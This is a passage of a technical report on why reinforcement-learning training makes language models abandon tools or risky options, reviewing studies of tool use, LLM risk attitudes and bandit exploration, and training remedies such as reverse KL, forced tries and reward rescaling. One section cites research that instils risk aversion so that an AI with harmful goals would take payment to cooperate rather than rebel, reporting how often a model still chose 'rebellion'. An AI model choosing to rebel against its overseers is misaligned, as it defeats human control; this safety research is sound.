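The same explanation may apply to zooming. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two vision-language models with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers. Qwen2.5-VL, which Su and colleagues also used, had no earlier training with the zoom tool, while Qwen3-VL did. They tested both models with and without the tool on six benchmarks. They also trained copies that never had access to the tool.

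| Model | Tested without the tool, before → after | Tested with the tool, before → after | Copy trained without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 48.4% → 63.4% | 41.9% → 65.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | 53.0% → 69.3% | 61.2% → 74.2% | 67.8% |

Outcome-only training did not make Qwen2.5-VL or Qwen3-VL abandon the tool. Having the tool throughout raised Qwen2.5-VL's score by only about one point compared with never having it. The gain for Qwen3-VL was about six points, so abandoning the tool would have lowered its score more. Around 80% of the training questions came from two collections made up mainly of high-resolution images, chosen to encourage zooming. The models' continued tool use on this data fits the claim in *Pixel Reasoner* that questions that don't need the tool contribute to models abandoning it.

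Qwen2.5-VL mostly learned to avoid introducing errors when it used the zoom tool. On questions it could solve without zooming, responses that zoomed were wrong 40% of the time before training and 4% after. On questions it could not solve without zooming, responses that zoomed were right 10% of the time before training and 13% after.

Ma and colleagues examined 100 questions that the trained Qwen2.5-VL got wrong without zooming and judged that the model should have zoomed in on 82 of them. But if zooming worked 13% of the time, it would have corrected only about 11 of those answers, so the 82 cases are weaker evidence of neglect than they seem. Adding 0.1 points for correct answers that used the tool made this model zoom more, which fixed more errors but also caused more, and its skill improved only modestly.

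Helm and Gurevych (2026), in *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum*, also found that a model could do well without zooming. They trained Qwen2.5-VL without tools on the image questions from the *Pixel Reasoner* data. It averaged 72.6% on four benchmarks, while Su and colleagues' finished model scored 72.3% with its tool. On InfographicVQA, which supplied some of the training questions, the tool-free model scored higher than every zooming model they compared.

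Zooming was far more useful when the relevant detail was tiny. Helm and Gurevych built images from grids of muffins and chihuahuas, which look alike from a distance, and asked what a particular cell contained. With 256 cells, the model trained without tools was right 58.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model trained with a small reward for correct answers that used the tool reached 75.3%. A model may therefore give up zooming without losing accuracy on its training questions, yet do much worse on questions like these.

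Their further training runs also support the case for practice. They trained the *Pixel Reasoner* model from before reinforcement learning, rewarding only accuracy. Its tool use started at 60% to 90%, with 85% of calls succeeding, but began to decline about a third of the way through training and ended near zero. Models that had first practised zooming under a tool reward gained one to two points with the tool when they switched to an accuracy-only reward. Practice had evidently made the tool useful enough for the accuracy reward alone to sustain its use.

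### The forced-use test

To test whether a model was right to abandon a tool, an experimenter can randomly assign questions to attempts where the trained model must use the tool and attempts where it can't, then compare the success rates. The assignment should be random because a model left to choose may save the tool for harder questions. A benchmark score taken after the model has abandoned the tool isn't enough to tell whether it was right to do so.

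If the model does poorly when forced to use the tool, the tool may still have been worth learning. To find out, the experimenter trains one copy of the model with enough required or rewarded tool use to build skill, and another without the tool, using the same questions and computing budget. Together with the forced-use result, this comparison shows whether the tool was unhelpful or the model hadn't yet learned to use it.

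| Forced use after training | Copy trained to use the option | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Beats doing without it | Not needed | The model undervalues the option as it stands |
| Does worse | Beats the copy trained without it | The option lacked practice |
| Does worse | Does no better | Dropping it was right for these tasks |

The first result would not prove that bad luck caused the avoidance, since overgeneralising can also cause it. Small differences also take many attempts to detect. If success rates are near 50%, an experiment needs about 1,600 independent attempts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference at statistical significance.

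The prompt can also distort the comparison between attempts with and without the tool. When Ma and colleagues described the zoom tool to untrained models but blocked its use, accuracy was 5.8 points lower for Qwen2.5-VL and 13.0 points lower for Qwen3-VL than when the prompt didn't mention the tool. The prompt for attempts without the tool should therefore not mention it.

*SAAS* (2026) already uses a similar comparison during training. For each question, it runs one group of attempts with search disabled and another with search available, then compares how many succeed. It repeats this as the model changes, because a question that once needed a search may later become answerable from memory. The comparison is meant to discourage unnecessary searches, but it could also reveal useful searches that a model has stopped making. For that purpose, the second group would have to be required to search,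 because an agent that has abandoned search won't use it even when it is available.

The choice of test questions matters as much as forcing the model to backtrack. Backtracking might lower the puzzle scores of the model Maniparambil and colleagues trained and still help it with olympiad problems. Abandoning backtracking would then be correct for the puzzles, and the error would be abandoning it in mathematics too.

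## Risk attitudes measured in language models

A model can stop using one tool without avoiding risk in general. Researchers measure general risk attitudes by offering models gambles unrelated to their training tasks. In some tests the odds are in the prompt, and in others the model has to learn them from results within one conversation.

The hot stove effect works through a wrong estimate of an option's value, but a model has nothing to estimate when the prompt states the odds. A model that undervalues a particular tool after bad luck in training could therefore still judge a described gamble correctly, unless it had generalized from avoiding that tool to avoiding anything that might fail.

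### Gambles with stated odds

In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) compared six open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They gave each model a 13-item questionnaire that financial planners use, in which higher scores mean more tolerance for risk. They also had the models choose between pairs of lotteries and looked for a utility function that would predict the choices. A utility function assigns a subjective value to each payoff.

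| Model | Questionnaire score | Lottery choices the best utility function predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 27.8 | 70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 25.6 | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 26.9 | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 22.7 | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-MATH-7B | 27.8 | 74% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 24.9 | 60% |

The instruction-tuned versions scored 2 and 4 points lower than their base models. Changing the prompt's wording had a much larger effect. The tuned Qwen model scored 44.6 when the prompt encouraged risk taking and 15.9 when it encouraged caution.

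All six scores fall in the questionnaire's "average" band, which Wang, Li and Chen describe as risk-neutral. But one item offers a choice of $1,000 for certain, a 50% chance of $5,000, a 25% chance of $10,000 or a 5% chance of $100,000. The last option is worth $5,000 on average, at least twice as much as any other, so a risk-neutral player would take it and get the highest score for that item. An average score therefore suggests some risk aversion.

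It is doubtful that some models have a stable risk attitude to measure. The best utility function for the DeepSeek model predicted only 60% of its lottery choices, when random guessing would predict half. The paper's abstract reports that utility functions fit models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback less well than instruction-tuned models. However, the poorly fitted models in the table are the two base models, a mathematics model and a reasoning model distilled from a larger one. The comparison can't isolate the effect of any kind of reinforcement learning, let alone the effect of seeing only the results of chosen options, because the models differ in many other parts of their training.

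Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, measured the risk attitudes of 50 models on five tasks, asking each question 100 times. Models that an outside ranking rated as safer tended to take less risk, but the relationship was weak. In the two tasks with reported figures, the safety ranking accounted for about 9% and 8% of the variation in risk ranking.

To test for a causal link, the study fine-tuned five of the models on 178 examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers. Mistral-7B, which started with the weakest safeguards, changed the most.

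| Task | Original Mistral | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated willingness to take risks, 0 to 10 | 6.28 | 4.05 |
| Dollars bet out of 10 | 5.65 | 1.05 |
| Dollars bet out of 100 | 58.75 | 0 |
| Choice among six lotteries, 1 (safest) to 6 | 4.05 | 2.00 |
| Investment in a stock fund instead of bonds, 0 to 10 | 5.84 | 3.49 |

A player loses the stake with probability 0.67 and wins two and a half times the stake with probability 0.33, so each dollar bet earns about 15 cents on average. A risk-neutral player would bet everything. The tuned model bet nothing even when instructed to be risk-loving, whereas the original model bet $8.16 out of $10 under the same instruction.

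Across the five models, a 10% rise in the score for ethical answers went with a 2% to 8% fall in risk taking. The estimate rests on only five models, though each answered hundreds of times, and GPT-4o, which already scored above 90% on ethics, hardly changed. The regression also compares each tuned model with its original, so it can't separate the effect of the examples' ethical content from other effects of fine-tuning on a few short answers. Mistral's score on a sentiment test, for instance, fell from 70% to 17%.

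The tuning can't have caused a hot stove effect, because the model never tried a gamble during it. It was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the answers it is given. Caution in a released model is therefore weak evidence that bad luck during outcome-based training made it cautious, since fine-tuning on a small set of polite refusals and honest answers can also make a model cautious.

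### Options that models never try

When the prompt doesn't give the odds, models often neglect options they haven't tried. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemma 2 models bandit problems described in words, such as choosing between coloured buttons in a room. Each prompt listed the model's recent choices and payoffs. When the models wrote out their reasoning before each choice, with ten buttons and 50 rounds, the 2-billion-parameter model tried four buttons on average, and the 9- and 27-billion-parameter models tried between six and seven. They rarely tried a new button after about ten rounds. Without written reasoning, each model tried only two or three buttons.

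The largest model often failed to act on its own correct calculations. Schmied and colleagues asked it to write out the UCB algorithm, which gives a bonus to options that have been tried less, and then follow it. In 64% of the cases where it correctly calculated which button the algorithm would select, it instead pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried.

In another condition, the researchers had every button tried once at the start, and performance improved greatly. This suggests that the models lacked information about the neglected buttons and had no particular aversion to them. But all buttons in a problem had equally variable payoffs, so the experiment can't show whether the models avoid options with more variable payoffs.

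*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that models committed early in a task with only two options. A model had to pass arithmetic questions to one of two partners, which answered correctly 60% and 50% of the time. It saw each partner's record before every choice. In 30 runs of 50 rounds, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 mostly settled on one partner within a few rounds and stayed with it, and in many runs they chose the weaker one.

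A model can reason well and still pick the weaker partner, because even after 25 questions to each, the weaker partner would have the better record about one time in five. The models' mistake was to stop checking after only a handful of answers, which were too few to tell the partners apart. Telling models to balance exploration and exploitation didn't reliably help. In more complex tasks run by Choi, Li and colleagues, models given this instruction often did worse than if they had picked partners at random.

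The models that settled on the weaker partner may have done so because the better partner happened to fail early, which would be a hot stove effect. But the published distribution of choices doesn't show what happened just before each model settled. The two partners' results also vary by almost the same amount, so the experiment tests lock-in rather than risk aversion.

### Staying after a loss and leaving after a negative payoff

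Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) found in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* that models often stay with an option after bad results, whereas a hot stove learner would leave it. They had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 choose between two planets 100 times per run, with 200 runs per condition. The models had to answer with a single letter, so they couldn't reason in writing first.

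In one condition, both planets yielded gold a quarter of the time. Under the most predictable sampling settings, DeepSeek and Gemini switched planets after 3% of their failures, and GPT-4.1 after 9%. In at least 90% of runs, each model chose the same planet at least 80 times out of 100. The models nearly always began with the planet listed first in the prompt. With more random sampling, they switched somewhat more often, but most of the pattern remained.

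These models kept choosing the first planet and neglected the second, even without bad luck there. The learning rule that Wang, Ward and Zhang fitted to the choices may explain why. Both planets start with a value of 0, and a failed visit also pays 0, so failures never lower the current planet's estimated value below that of an untried one. A learner that nearly always picks the option with the highest estimated value will therefore tend to stay with the first planet that pays.

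The same reasoning predicts that a payoff below 0 should make a model try other options, and *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) found that it does. In the main experiment, three options paid either about 75, 50 and 25 points or about −25, −50 and −75. The second set is the first minus 100, so the differences between options are the same. Models generally tried more options when the payoffs were negative, except where they already tried all three with positive payoffs.

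Austin and colleagues then fixed the model's first choice and set its payoff between −2 and 2. For Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B, the probability of switching on the next turn jumped when the payoff fell below 0. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite showed the effect in only one clothing-recommendation task. Each condition had 10 or 20 repetitions, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

This finding conflicts with the idea that language models simply explore too little, but it fits the first half of the hot stove effect, in which a disappointing result drives the model away from an option. If the alternatives also pay less than 0, the model keeps trying different options and may return to the first. If one of them pays a sure 0, the model might stay there and never get the evidence that the first result was bad luck. The main experiment did not test this case because all its average payoffs had the same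 sign. A choice between a sure 0 and a gamble on +1 or −1 would test it.

The sensitivity to sign also complicates testing for loss aversion by adding the same amount to every payoff. The addition can change the choices of a language model that expects payoffs near 0, even if the model isn't loss averse.

Names can also make a model avoid an option. When Austin and colleagues named the worst option "Highest" and the best one "Lowest", Qwen3-32B incurred 79% of the greatest possible loss in the version that described the task as a bandit problem, compared with 16% when the names were random codes. A model may therefore avoid a tool because of what its name suggests, even if the tool has never given it a bad result.

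### Rare events and recent results

*LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025) tested whether models underweight rare outcomes, as people often do when they learn from experience. People and two older models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, chose 100 times between a sure payoff of 0 and a gamble. The ranges in the table cover two ways of showing the model the history of choices.

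| Gamble | Average payoff | People gambled | Gemini gambled | GPT gambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 nine times in ten, otherwise −10 | −0.1 | 71% | 74–85% | 82–90% |
| −1 nine times in ten, otherwise +10 | +0.1 | 28% | 14–16% | 33–49% |

Both models usually accepted the gamble with the rare large loss, although it loses on average, and usually declined the one with the rare prize, although it gains on average. The hot stove effect can't explain this because participants saw the foregone payoff in every round. Recency explains much of it. A rule that picks whichever option paid more in the last round matches 78% to 91% of the models' choices and 67% of people's. After the rare loss of 10, the models mostly avoided the gamble for one round and then went back to it.

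The models could return to the gamble because they saw it winning again while they were choosing the other option. If the experimenter hid the payoffs of options not chosen, a learner that remembers only the last payoff from each option would gamble until its first loss, after ten rounds on average, and then never gamble again. Over 100 rounds, it would gamble about 10% of the time, down from about 90% when it can see those payoffs. Removing one sentence from the prompt would show whether real models do the same. The planet experiment gives some reason to doubt that they would, since models there rarely switched after a failure, but those failures carried no penalty.

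### What reinforcement learning did to exploration

These experiments test finished models, and most can't show which stage of training produced the behaviour. Schmied and colleagues, however, measured exploration before and after reinforcement learning. They trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on a pool of 512 bandit problems, using a PPO-like update rule and a KL anchor, then tested it on new problems. During training, the model received payoffs only from the buttons it pressed.

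After 10,000 updates, the model tried fewer of the ten buttons than before training. After 30,000 updates, the share it tried was about 12 percentage points higher than before training. Someone who stopped at the first measurement would have concluded that reinforcement learning reduces exploration.

Training also weakened the model's tendency to choose whichever button appeared most often in its history. When the history contained at most ten repetitions of a button, the share of such choices fell from 70% to 35%. With many repetitions, the tendency largely remained.

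The training probably helped exploration by crediting each choice with the payoffs that followed it within the same 50 rounds. A try that uncovered a better button could therefore earn reward even if its own payoff was low. Single-step training lacks this benefit because an attempt with an unfamiliar tool earns only its own result. Even so, the model tried only about half of the buttons. An extra point for each first try of a button raised that share to about 70%.

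The result concerns how the model responds to feedback within a conversation. The payoffs changed from problem to problem, so training was unlikely to store a low estimate of any particular button in the weights. It could store a low estimate of a refactoring tool that an agent uses throughout training, and better exploration in new bandit problems wouldn't show that the agent has stopped undervaluing that tool.

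### Whether a learned attitude spreads

If training makes a model avoid certain gambles, whether this matters elsewhere depends on how far the avoidance generalises. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) studied how far risk aversion generalises when researchers instil it deliberately. They want risk-averse models for safety reasons, because an AI system with harmful goals might then accept a modest payment for cooperating rather than attempt a rebellion that was unlikely to succeed.

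In one study, researchers trained Qwen3-8B on gambles with prizes of up to $100 and tested it on gambles over astronomically large resources, where it could cooperate for a likelier but smaller gain or rebel for a less likely but enormous one. Before training, it cooperated in about 2% of cases. Supervised fine-tuning raised this to about 70%. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one given answer over another, raised it to 52%, and activation steering, which adjusts the model's internal activity directly, raised it to 39%.

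The risk attitude transferred across 98 orders of magnitude, though even the best models still rebelled about a third of the time. It also partly transferred to other goods, such as computing time and lives saved.

Wang, Li and Chen found narrower effects when they used DPO to teach six models particular risk attitudes through two-option lotteries. With a strongly risk-seeking target, the models chose the option that matched the target 94% to 98% of the time on new lotteries of the same kind, and 79% to 86% of the time when there were four options. On a separate questionnaire, models trained this way changed their attitudes to financial risks most, and their attitudes to health, social, ethical and recreational risks much less. But the examples that made Mistral refuse bets weren't about gambling. How far an attitude spreads evidently depends on the training data and the model.

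All three teams specified which answers the model should give or prefer. Every lottery example favoured the same rule, which makes the rule easy to generalise. Plain policy-gradient training on gambles lacks this consistency because lucky results reinforce taking a gamble as strongly as unlucky results discourage it. Over many different gambles, the effects of luck should mostly cancel out, leaving no general rule for the model to learn.

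Group normalisation is more worrying in this respect because its bias against rarely tried gambles that usually lose is the same on every prompt. A model that generalised from this bias would learn to favour whatever usually wins and ignore the size of the stakes. The experiments on deliberate training make this generalisation plausible, but none of them used outcome rewards.

### Designing a decisive experiment

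None of these studies varied the spread of payoffs during reinforcement learning while keeping the average payoff fixed, and then measured the model's attitude to risk. An experiment that did could answer this report's question much more directly.

The model would learn to choose between two invented tools at a time. The tools would have random codes as names and appear in varying order, so that neither names nor positions could influence the choice. The prompt would include no odds or earlier results, so the model could store what it learned only in its weights. One tool in each pair would always give a reward of 1. The other would be one of four gambles that each give an average reward of 1.1, so avoiding any of them would lower the model's expected reward.

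The last two columns give the expected advantage of a single gamble in a group of eight attempts where the other seven take the safe tool.

| Gamble | Standard deviation | Chance of beating the safe 1 | Advantage without division | Advantage with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: 0.9 or 1.3, equally likely | 0.2 | 50% | +0.09 | 0 |
| Wide: 0.1 or 2.1, equally likely | 1 | 50% | +0.09 | 0 |
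| Rare prize: 4.1 one time in ten, otherwise 0.77 | 1 | 10% | +0.09 | −2.12 |
| Rare loss: −1.9 one time in ten, otherwise 1.43 | 1 | 90% | +0.09 | +2.12 |

The narrow and wide gambles differ only in spread, so if training without the division led models to abandon the wide gamble more often, the spread would be the cause. In the idealised calculation from the section on policy gradients, a learner with a step size of 1 nearly abandoned a gamble like the wide one in about one run in five. For the narrow gamble, this would happen in fewer than one run in a million. Real training averages over many attempts per update, so the difference would be much smaller, and the experiment should include some runs with a high learning rate to make it visible.

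The rare prize and the rare loss have the same average and the same standard deviation. With the division, training should eliminate choices of the rare prize and promote choices of the rare loss. Without it, the average updates are equal, so any remaining difference must come from chance or from other parts of the algorithm, such as clipping.

A model that abandons a good gamble isn't necessarily cautious, because luck can also lead it to favour a bad one. The experiment therefore needs a matching set of gambles that pay 0.9 on average. In the idealised calculation, the wide version of such a gamble reaches 95% of choices in about 15% of runs. The evidence would point to caution if models abandoned good gambles more often, relative to how often they settled on bad ones, than this calculation predicts for the step size and group size used.

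To test whether selective sampling causes the avoidance, the experimenter would train more copies of the model in which each tool gets four of the eight attempts, whatever the model would have chosen. The training program can do this by writing the tool's code at the start of the answer. A gamble that is better by 0.1 then gets an average push of 0.2 per group, compared with 0.033 in ordinary training when the model picks it 5% of the time. If models abandon the wide gamble in ordinary training but not under equal sampling, the avoidance comes from the missing results.

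The comparison needs many pairs of tools, because the model will probably end up almost always choosing the same tool within each pair. Detecting a difference between 50% and 60% in the share of pairs where the model settles on the gamble requires about 390 independent pairs in each condition. Pairs within one training run aren't fully independent because they share weights, so the pairs should come from several runs.

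After training, the experimenter would ask each model what the tools pay on average, to see whether it holds a false belief about them or only avoids them. Each model would also choose among described gambles with new names and stated odds, as it did before training. If the models trained on wide gambles now declined more of these gambles than the models trained on narrow ones, training would have changed their general attitude to risk. If they avoided only the codes seen in training, the effect would be limited to those tools.

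## Exploration and off-policy correction in language-model training

The hot stove argument applies only if a model stops trying an option after bad results and so gets no further results from it. Exploration methods keep the model trying the option. Training on attempts from outside the current policy supplies results even after the model has stopped. The importance ratios already built into PPO and GRPO correct for off-policy data, but they neither keep the model trying the option nor supply further results from it. Some developers instead train models to seek or avoid variation, which changes the models' choices without correcting any misjudgement.

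### Temperature, entropy bonuses and the reverse KL

Raising the sampling temperature is the simplest form of exploration. A temperature of T divides the log-odds between any two next tokens by T, so a temperature above 1 makes rare choices more common. If the refactoring tool has a probability of 0.001 at temperature 1, the model chooses it in 1% of attempts at temperature 1.5 and in 3% at temperature 2. The higher temperature also makes every other token more random, including those in the tool call and the code that follows. Some attempts then fail because of the added randomness, and training counts these failures against whatever the model was trying.

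An entropy bonus rewards the policy for spreading its probability evenly. With two options, it has the same effect as a KL anchor to a policy that picks each option half the time. Its pull is therefore scaled by the same factor, h(1 − h), where h is the option's share of attempts, and weakens as h shrinks.

Che and colleagues prove that a class of regularisers (terms that restrain the policy during training) loses force in this way. With a softmax policy, a regulariser's gradient with respect to the log-odds is its gradient with respect to h multiplied by h(1 − h). To keep its force as h shrinks, the regulariser therefore needs a gradient in h that grows in proportion to 1/h, but the gradients of the entropy bonus and the usual KL anchor grow only logarithmically.

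The reverse KL steepens fast enough. The usual anchor averages over the trained model's outputs, so it hardly registers an option that has vanished from them. The reverse KL averages over the original model's outputs instead. If the original model chose the option with probability h₀, the pull on the log-odds is

β(h₀ − h)  (10)

This approaches βh₀ as the probability of choosing the option approaches zero. The table compares the pulls, in units of β, for an option that the original model chose half the time.

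| Current share of attempts | Entropy bonus or usual KL anchor | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| 0.1% | 0.007 | 0.50 |
| 0.001% | 0.0001 | 0.50 |

Suppose β is 0.01 and training lowers the tool's probability as if the tool were worth 0.5 less than editing by hand. With the reverse KL, tool use settles at about 1% of attempts, which is often enough to keep producing results. With the usual anchor or an entropy bonus of the same strength, it settles at a fraction of 2 × 10⁻²² of attempts.

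The reverse KL protects bad options as strongly as good ones, and it does little for options the original model rarely used, because its pull never exceeds βh₀. Minimising it also requires outputs from the original model, because this amounts to training the model to reproduce them. Che and colleagues note that standard training doesn't use it.

They also measured the fading directly. After their 1.5-billion-parameter model stopped answering questions, the reward gradient was 0 on a fixed test batch, and the gradient from the KL anchor was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. In the control run, which kept answering, the reward gradient at the same step was 108.

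Penalising the distance between the old and new weights avoids the fading factor, but it worked only partly in the simulations. When the model had a moderately good signal of which questions it could answer, it answered 23% of them, close to the 26% of the best policy. With a weak signal it answered none, although the best policy would have answered 3.5%. DAPO's practice of discarding groups with equal rewards doesn't help, because filling a batch with informative groups requires generating correspondingly more attempts, so the average push per generated attempt stays the same.

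### Bonuses, forced tries and second chances

A bonus for a neglected option targets the problem more directly. In Haupt and Narayanan's optimistic algorithm, the bonus counts towards an option's score even while the option goes unused. A policy-gradient learner receives the bonus only when an attempt earns it, so a fixed bonus b adds just 0.001b to the push on an option used in 0.1% of attempts. A bonus of b/√h, where h is the option's share of attempts, raises the push to about 0.03b, and only a bonus of b/h keeps it at b. *Pixel Reasoner* could use a small bonus because the model still used its visual operations when the bonus took effect.

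Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* that entropy and count-based bonuses also have the drawback of adding a second objective, which developers have to balance carefully against the task reward.

Forced tries happen whether or not the model would choose the option. Suppose the training program makes one attempt in every group of eight use the tool, and the tool is better than manual editing by 0.1. If the program then treats the forced attempt like any other, the average push towards the tool is 0.0875 per group. In ordinary training, where the model uses the tool in 0.1% of attempts, the push is 0.0007, which is 125 times smaller. Forced tries also average out early luck, which weakens the premise that risky options tend to look bad at the start. Che and colleagues' repair for abstention is to have the model answer every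 question during training, which amounts to a forced try on every prompt.

Another approach gives failed attempts credit for later success. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2026) trains an agent on up to three consecutive attempts at the same task. After each failure, the agent writes a reflection that it can read on the next attempt. The training method, LaMer, credits each attempt with its own reward, plus 0.6 times the next attempt's reward and 0.36 times the reward of the attempt after that. If the reward for success is 1, a failed first attempt followed by success on the second receives 0.6, while ordinary training would give it 0.

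The paper compared LaMer with GiGPO, a relative of GRPO, on a 4-billion-parameter model, giving both methods the same number of attempts per update. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Task | GiGPO, one attempt | GiGPO, three attempts | LaMer, one attempt | LaMer, three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (box-pushing puzzle) | 41.6 | 44.1 | 42.4 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | 52.0 | 55.1 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
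| Webshop (online shopping) | 73.4 | 75.2 | 67.8 | 89.1 |

Exploration raised success within three attempts in all three tasks but lowered first-attempt success in two of them, which would be a disadvantage where users give the agent only one attempt. The method also requires tasks that can restart from the same position and, like the bandit training of Schmied and colleagues, it mainly teaches the agent to explore within a conversation.

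### What importance ratios and clipping do

Importance ratios resemble Haupt and Narayanan's propensity reweighting, but they correct for the change in the policy between sampling an attempt and training on it. If a model uses the tool with probability 0.001 per attempt and makes eight attempts at each of 100 bugs, the batch of 800 attempts will contain 0.8 tool uses on average, and 45% of such batches will contain none. A ratio can't help in those batches because there is no result from using the tool to multiply.

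Suppose the tool comes up once and succeeds where manual editing failed. As the program takes several update steps on the batch, the tool's probability rises, and the ratio rises with it. Once the ratio reaches 1.2, a common upper limit, clipping stops this attempt from contributing further. By then the tool's probability has risen from 0.1% to 0.12%, while an option at 50% could have reached 60% under the same limit. If each successful batch multiplied the tool's probability by 1.2, it would take 35 such batches to reach 50%. With a limit of 1.28, it would take 26. These figures are approximate because a single large step can overshoot the limit and updates on other prompts also change the tool's probability.

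Clipping does less to protect a rare option when training reinforces the alternatives. If the model edits by hand in 90% of attempts and uses the tool in the other 10%, successful manual edits can raise the manual share to 99.9%, which is a probability ratio of 1.11. The tool's share would then fall to 0.1% without the ratio for manual editing reaching the clipping limit.

The limit also helps balance successes against failures. *ASymPO* (2026) explains that clipping and a common sampling policy keep all attempts in a group on a similar scale. Without them, positive and negative advantages that add up to zero can still have unequal effects on the update, which makes training unstable. The cancellation of good and bad luck in equation (5) relies on the same balance.

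Applying the ratio strictly would undo the benefit of forced tries. If the program uses the tool in one attempt in eight but the model would have used it in one in 1,000, the ratio is 0.008. Multiplying the push of 0.0875 by 0.008 gives 0.0007, the same push as in ordinary training. The ratio is meant to recover the average update that the current policy would have produced, and for a rare option that update is close to zero. Raising the temperature to 1.5 and then correcting for it also leaves the average push unchanged, though the push is less noisy because it comes from ten times as many tries.

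### Dividing rewards by frequency

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, remove the disadvantage of rare outcomes by changing the reward. Their method, inverse probability scaling, uses

scaled reward = reward / max(share of the group with the same outcome, ε)  (11)

where ε prevents extremely large values. In a group of 16, an outcome that occurs twice has its reward multiplied by 8, and one that occurs eight times has it multiplied by 2.

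An outcome with probability p and reward r then contributes p · (r/p) = r on average, however rare it is. Sinha and colleagues show that the score from which softmax computes the outcome's probability changes at the rate

r − p · (sum of the rewards of all outcomes)  (12)

This is zero when p equals the outcome's share of the total reward. Training therefore leads to a policy that chooses each outcome in proportion to its reward, provided no reward is negative.

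For example, suppose the tool fixes 70% of bugs and manual editing fixes 50%. The policy settles on using the tool 58% of the time and succeeds in 62% of attempts. Always using the tool would succeed in 70%, so the method permanently loses some reward. However, it also strongly counteracts any drift toward abandoning the tool. When the policy uses the tool in only 0.1% of attempts, the average push on the log-odds is 1.4, compared with 0.0004 for the plain policy gradient.

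Sinha and colleagues tested inverse probability scaling on a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. GRPO reached both early in training but ended up going to the first nearly every time, even with an entropy bonus. Choosing evenly among the 42 paths would lead there 83% of the time, so a bonus for varied paths doesn't ensure varied destinations. With inverse probability scaling, the policy kept visiting both at similar rates.

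They also trained language models on problems with many valid answers, such as finding all the causal diagrams that fit a set of experiments. The table shows the percentage of valid answers that the trained models found.

| Task | GRPO | With inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal diagrams | 16.0 | 43.9 |
| Three-dimensional structures | 31.6 | 90.0 |
| Genetic interaction rules | 9.5 | 60.7 |

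In a drug-discovery task, a model trained with the method found 1,580 different molecules above the stricter of two quality thresholds, compared with 418 for the standard method. These tests measure variety among good outcomes, not whether the method makes a model return to a good option it dropped after bad luck.

Sinha and colleagues' equations support a narrower claim than their statement that the loss of variety is inevitable when training maximises expected reward. If all outcomes earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the average update changes nothing. The probabilities of two equally good options diverge only while the policy also sometimes chooses something worse, because the more common of the two is then reinforced more.

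The method depends on a noisy estimate of how common each outcome is. In a group of 16 attempts, any outcome that occurs has a share of at least one sixteenth, so its reward is never multiplied by more than 16. An option chosen in 0.1% of attempts appears in only 1.6% of such groups, so the average update toward it again shrinks with its probability. Larger groups would help in principle, but they allow larger multipliers and less stable updates. With ε set to 0.2, the share of causal diagrams found was 43.9% with groups of 16, 25.6% with groups of 32 and 42.2% with groups of 64. Sinha and colleagues add that the method doesn't work directly with learned critics such as PPO's.

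In these tasks, an attempt's text determines its reward. With a gamble, the same choice can win or lose, so the result also depends on what counts as an outcome. If the win and the loss counted as separate outcomes, the division would cancel the odds as well as the model's propensity, and a prize won one time in 100 would count as much as one won every time.

Fully dividing each outcome by the propensity of the chosen option avoids this, but the noise then favours gambling. For the gamble on +1 or −1 in equation (6), the variance of the policy update is 18 when the policy gambles 5% of the time, 0.5 at 50% and 0.003 at 95%. Chance outcomes therefore soon shift a policy that avoids the gamble, but hardly move one that nearly always takes it. This matches Haupt and Narayanan's finding that full reweighting makes epsilon-greedy risk-seeking.

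### Results from outside the policy

In language-model training, the closest equivalent to a foregone payoff is the result of an attempt that the current policy didn't choose to make. The attempt can come from a stronger model, from earlier in the model's own training, or from a counterfactual rollout, in which the program returns to the decision point and runs the alternative.

Counterfactual rollouts come closest to true foregone payoffs. A coding agent that has edited a file by hand can start again from the same files with the refactoring tool, and the program can compare the two results. This takes an extra attempt and an environment that the program can reset. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) uses a related idea for hard problems, giving the model the first part of another policy's attempt and letting it continue from there.

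*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces LUFFY, a method that trains a model on a stronger model's solutions as well as its own attempts. Each group of eight contains one correct solution by DeepSeek-R1 and seven attempts by the model in training. LUFFY calculates each one's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from its reward, without dividing by the standard deviation. If all seven of the model's attempts fail, DeepSeek-R1's solution has an advantage of 0.875 and each failed attempt has an advantage of −0.125. If four succeed, the advantage of DeepSeek-R1's solution falls to 0.375, and if all seven succeed, it is zero. The model therefore imitates DeepSeek-R1 most on problems it can't yet solve.

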